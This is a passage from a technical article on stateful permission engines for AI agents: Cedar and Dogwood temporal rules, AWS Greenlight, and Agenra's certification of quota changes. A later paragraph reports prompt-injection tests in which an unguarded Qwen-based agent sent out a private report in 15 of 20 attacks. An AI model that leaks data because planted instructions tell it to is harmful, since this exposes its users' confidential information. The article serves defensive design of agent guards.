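The firm can also get some assurance from Cedar's existing tools. It can copy its policy, then delete the temporal conditions from the permits and remove the temporal forbids. The copy allows everything the real policy allows, and probably more. If the solver proves that the copy never allows a single payment above $50,000, the real policy never does either. The method works only for prohibitions, so it can't show that an agent with a valid approval is able to pay.

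AWS's rule-drafting service, Greenlight, appears to go further. The analyst Frank Dickson says in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026) that a solver checks every order in which an agent could call its tools for any that break a rule. The rules can depend on what has already happened in the task. Millward (2026), in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*, adds that the service also checks for combinations of access that could lead to an unintended action.

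AWS's claim that companies will have to test each rule only once (Wheatley, 2026, *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*) is too optimistic, given the limits Dickson lists. The analysis assumes that tools correctly report what they did, so the proof does not cover an identity check that wrongly returns "verified". A rule written for one spelling of a value does not cover another spelling. Some checks also end without an answer.

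Greenlight's preview of a proposed change, which Pogorelec describes, covers only scenarios and recorded calls, so a workflow that appears in neither could still break.

### A wider permission that blocks work

Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, study how to change rules without breaking such workflows when an agent can use up its permissions. In their language, also called Agenra, each permission specifies an action, the objects it covers and a quota, the number of times the agent may use it. The engine goes through the permissions in order and counts each call against the first one that matches and has uses left.

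In their main example, an agent may delete two objects, A and B, once each. An administrator then widens the first permission:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First permission | Delete B, once | Delete A or B, once |
| Second permission | Delete A, once | Delete A, once |

The change seems to add freedom and take none away, but the order of the calls now matters:

| Agent's calls | Before | After |
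|---|---|---|
| Delete B, then A | B uses the first permission and A the second | The same |
| Delete A, then B | A uses the second permission and B the first | A uses the first permission, and the engine denies B |
| Delete A twice | The engine denies the second deletion | The two deletions use one permission each, and both succeed |

A workflow that used to succeed now fails, and the agent can delete A twice. Two ordinary checks miss this failure. Comparing single requests shows that the agent may still delete A and may still delete B, and a test run that deletes B first succeeds. Progent's test for policy changes, which compares the single calls that two policies allow, would classify this change only as an expansion.

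The payments firm could have the same problem with approvals. A manager might approve one payment to "Northgate or Westbrook" and another to Northgate only. If the agent pays Northgate first, the engine may use up the broader approval and leave none for Westbrook.

A better engine would charge the narrower permission first, but no such method works in every case. Adam Barth and John Mitchell proved this in 2006 for digital media licences. Suppose the permissions are "A or B" and "A or C", once each, and the agent begins by deleting A. The engine has to charge one permission before it sees the agent's next call. Charging "A or B" prevents the agent from deleting B next, and charging "A or C" prevents it from deleting C. An engine could avoid this problem by reassigning earlier charges, but the agent could still delete A twice.

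### Certifying a change

Shivakumar and colleagues say that a change preserves existing workflows if the new permissions allow every sequence of calls that the old ones allowed. Agenra can prove this without trying the sequences one by one, by means of a simulation. This is a list of pairs, each of which matches a state of the old permissions with a state of the new ones. A state records how many uses each permission has left. The list must meet two conditions:

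1. It contains the pair of starting states.
2. For every pair on the list, the new permissions allow every call that the old ones allow, and the pair of states after that call is also on the list.

If both conditions hold, the new permissions allow the first call of any old workflow. The resulting pair is on the list, so the new permissions also allow the second call, and so on to the end of the workflow.

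No such list exists for the widened permission. Both versions start with one use left of each permission, written (1, 1). After the agent deletes A, the old version is at (1, 0) and the new version is at (0, 1). The old version still lets the agent delete B but the new one doesn't, so the second condition fails.

If the administrator instead leaves the two permissions alone and adds a third at the end, "delete A, once", this list works:

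| Deleted so far | Uses left, old | Uses left, new |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| A | 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1 |
| B | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| A and B | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |

A Python program generates the list and a Lean program checks it, so a mistake in the list cannot lead to a false certificate. Three kinds of change need no list: raising a quota, adding a permission at the end, and swapping two neighbouring permissions that could never match the same call. The certificates assume that the engine handles one call at a time and that outside services give the same answers under both versions.

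The researchers tested the method on 51 changes, including all 24 orderings of a policy with four permissions. A separate program explored every possible sequence of calls and found that 21 changes preserved all the old workflows and 30 did not. Agenra certified exactly those 21. The three simple kinds of change accounted for 16 of the certificates, and the other five needed a list.

The researchers wrote these changes themselves, so the results don't show what share of real changes Agenra could certify. They also tried one real change, in which Dyad, an open-source tool for building apps with AI, raised its quota of free messages from five to ten. Agenra certified the increase. But Dyad returns a failed message to the user's quota and starts a new count when a time window ends. Agenra's model includes neither rule, so the certificate covers only successful messages within one window.

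The lack of a clock would also be a problem for the payments firm. Agenra's quotas count uses, so they cannot make an approval expire after an hour or add up dollars over 24 hours.

### Preserving workflows is different from security

The third permission for deleting A preserves every old workflow, but it also lets the agent delete A twice. The two properties can occur in any combination:

| | Nothing forbidden becomes possible | Something forbidden becomes possible |
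|---|---|---|
| Old workflows preserved | Swap the permissions for A and B | Add a second permission to delete A |
| An old workflow lost | Remove the permission to delete A | Widen the first permission to A or B |

In another of the paper's examples, an agent prepares a public summary of a private report, looks up Alice's address and sends her the summary once. Raising the number of lookups to two gets a certificate and does no harm, since the agent can check the address again. But a second send also gets a certificate, even though it breaks the rule that the agent sends the summary only once.

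A company therefore needs a second check, for forbidden sequences. Agenra does this by exploring every workflow up to a chosen length, which takes much longer than certifying a change:

| Check | Time |
|---|---|
| Certify a change | About 0.07 to 0.14 seconds |
| Explore the report task up to 6 steps | 0.8 seconds |
| Explore the report task up to 8 steps | 154 seconds |

Two more steps multiplied the time by almost 200, so the method suits only short tasks.

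Neither check can find a requirement missing from the policy. The first policy for the report task accepted any public text, not just the summary, so the agent could have sent Alice text from another source. The researchers later added a rule about where the text comes from.

The researchers tested the first policy with agents under attack. Without a guard, an agent running on the Qwen model sent out the raw report in 15 of 20 attacks. Agenra and a simple hand-written guard each reduced this to zero. The agent completed only 5 of the 20 tasks in each condition. In tests with Claude models on GitHub tasks, the attacks failed even without a guard. In these trials, Agenra was no better than ordinary code at blocking attacks, so the argument for using it depends on its checks of policy changes.

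### The cost of keeping a history

A stateful engine needs a reliable log, because small errors in the log can change its decisions. Suppose an approval is valid for one hour, and the clock on the machine that records approvals is ten minutes fast. If a manager approves a payment at 10:00, the log records the approval at 10:10, and the engine accepts it until 11:10 instead of 11:00.

InfoQ also lists consistent names for actions and fields among the requirements. If an update to the approval tool renames "payee" to "recipient", the approval rule no longer matches, and the engine denies payments that a manager has approved.

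The log also has to cover an agent's calls across different systems. AgentCore links these calls with a token that passes from one component to the next. According to AWS, a company that puts its own software between components must make that software forward the token. The gateway and all its targets must also be in the same AWS account and region, or temporal policies will not control the requests between them.

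Histories of tool calls hold sensitive data, so an organisation has to decide how long to keep them. The payments firm's log would contain payees and amounts. A log used to enforce the embargo would also show which agents had read files on which deals, so anyone who could read it could learn of a secret deal. Deleting events sooner reduces this danger but weakens the rules that depend on those events. AgentCore's 24-hour limit helps privacy but is too short for an embargo that lasts for months.

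Stateful decisions can also take longer as the log grows, though the measured times are small. Agenra took 1.27 to 3.04 milliseconds for whole workflows of three to five calls, including the tools, which were simple local programs. It took about another 22 milliseconds to set up each task. A Python version of the same checks took 0.76 to 1.52 milliseconds. MasuGate also added little delay in its tests.

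These tests used short histories or small databases, so they provide little evidence about an agent that has worked all day. AWS's documentation gives no typical evaluation time for Dogwood's temporal conditions, but AgentCore reports how many milliseconds each evaluation takes, so a firm can measure its own evaluation times.

Changing temporal rules is also disruptive, because AgentCore then ends the active sessions. AWS explains that the recorded history makes sense only alongside the rules in force when the session began. The firm would do best to change its rules at night, when no agent is waiting to use an approval. Agenra doesn't remove this difficulty, because its certificates apply to tasks that start afresh under the new permissions.

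### A few fixed forms or a general language?

A policy language can keep some analysis possible by offering policy authors only a few kinds of rule, as Agentproof does with its seven forms. Agenra limits what can change in its permissions to a set of counters and the addresses that the agent has looked up, so a program can pair old states with new ones. If rules could include arbitrary conditions on the past, a state would have to include much more of the history, and the list of pairs could become too long to check or even infinite.

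But if a small language couldn't express a rule, the payments firm would still have to enforce it in its own code, as with `matching_approval`. The solver could then prove a great deal, but only about the easy rules. A general language at least keeps the hard rules in one place, where an auditor can read them and test them on recorded calls.

Dogwood is a compromise, because its usual operators are shorthand for longer temporal formulas. Most policy authors need only these operators, and AWS can add more of them without rebuilding the engine. Analysis tools could start with the shorthand operators, which is a much smaller problem than analyzing the whole logic.

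*Tether* (2026) presents a verified stateful policy engine for agents, with a small language of its own. This kind of verification can show that an engine applies its rules exactly as written, but it does not show whether those rules give an agent too much freedom.

The payments firm should write each rule in the most limited language that can express it. The maximum for a single payment belongs in plain Cedar, where a solver can check every change. The limit of three payments in five minutes needs Dogwood, and the firm should write it as a forbid. A forbid can only remove permissions, so any request that the solver has proved the Cedar rules never allow will still be denied after the firm adds it.
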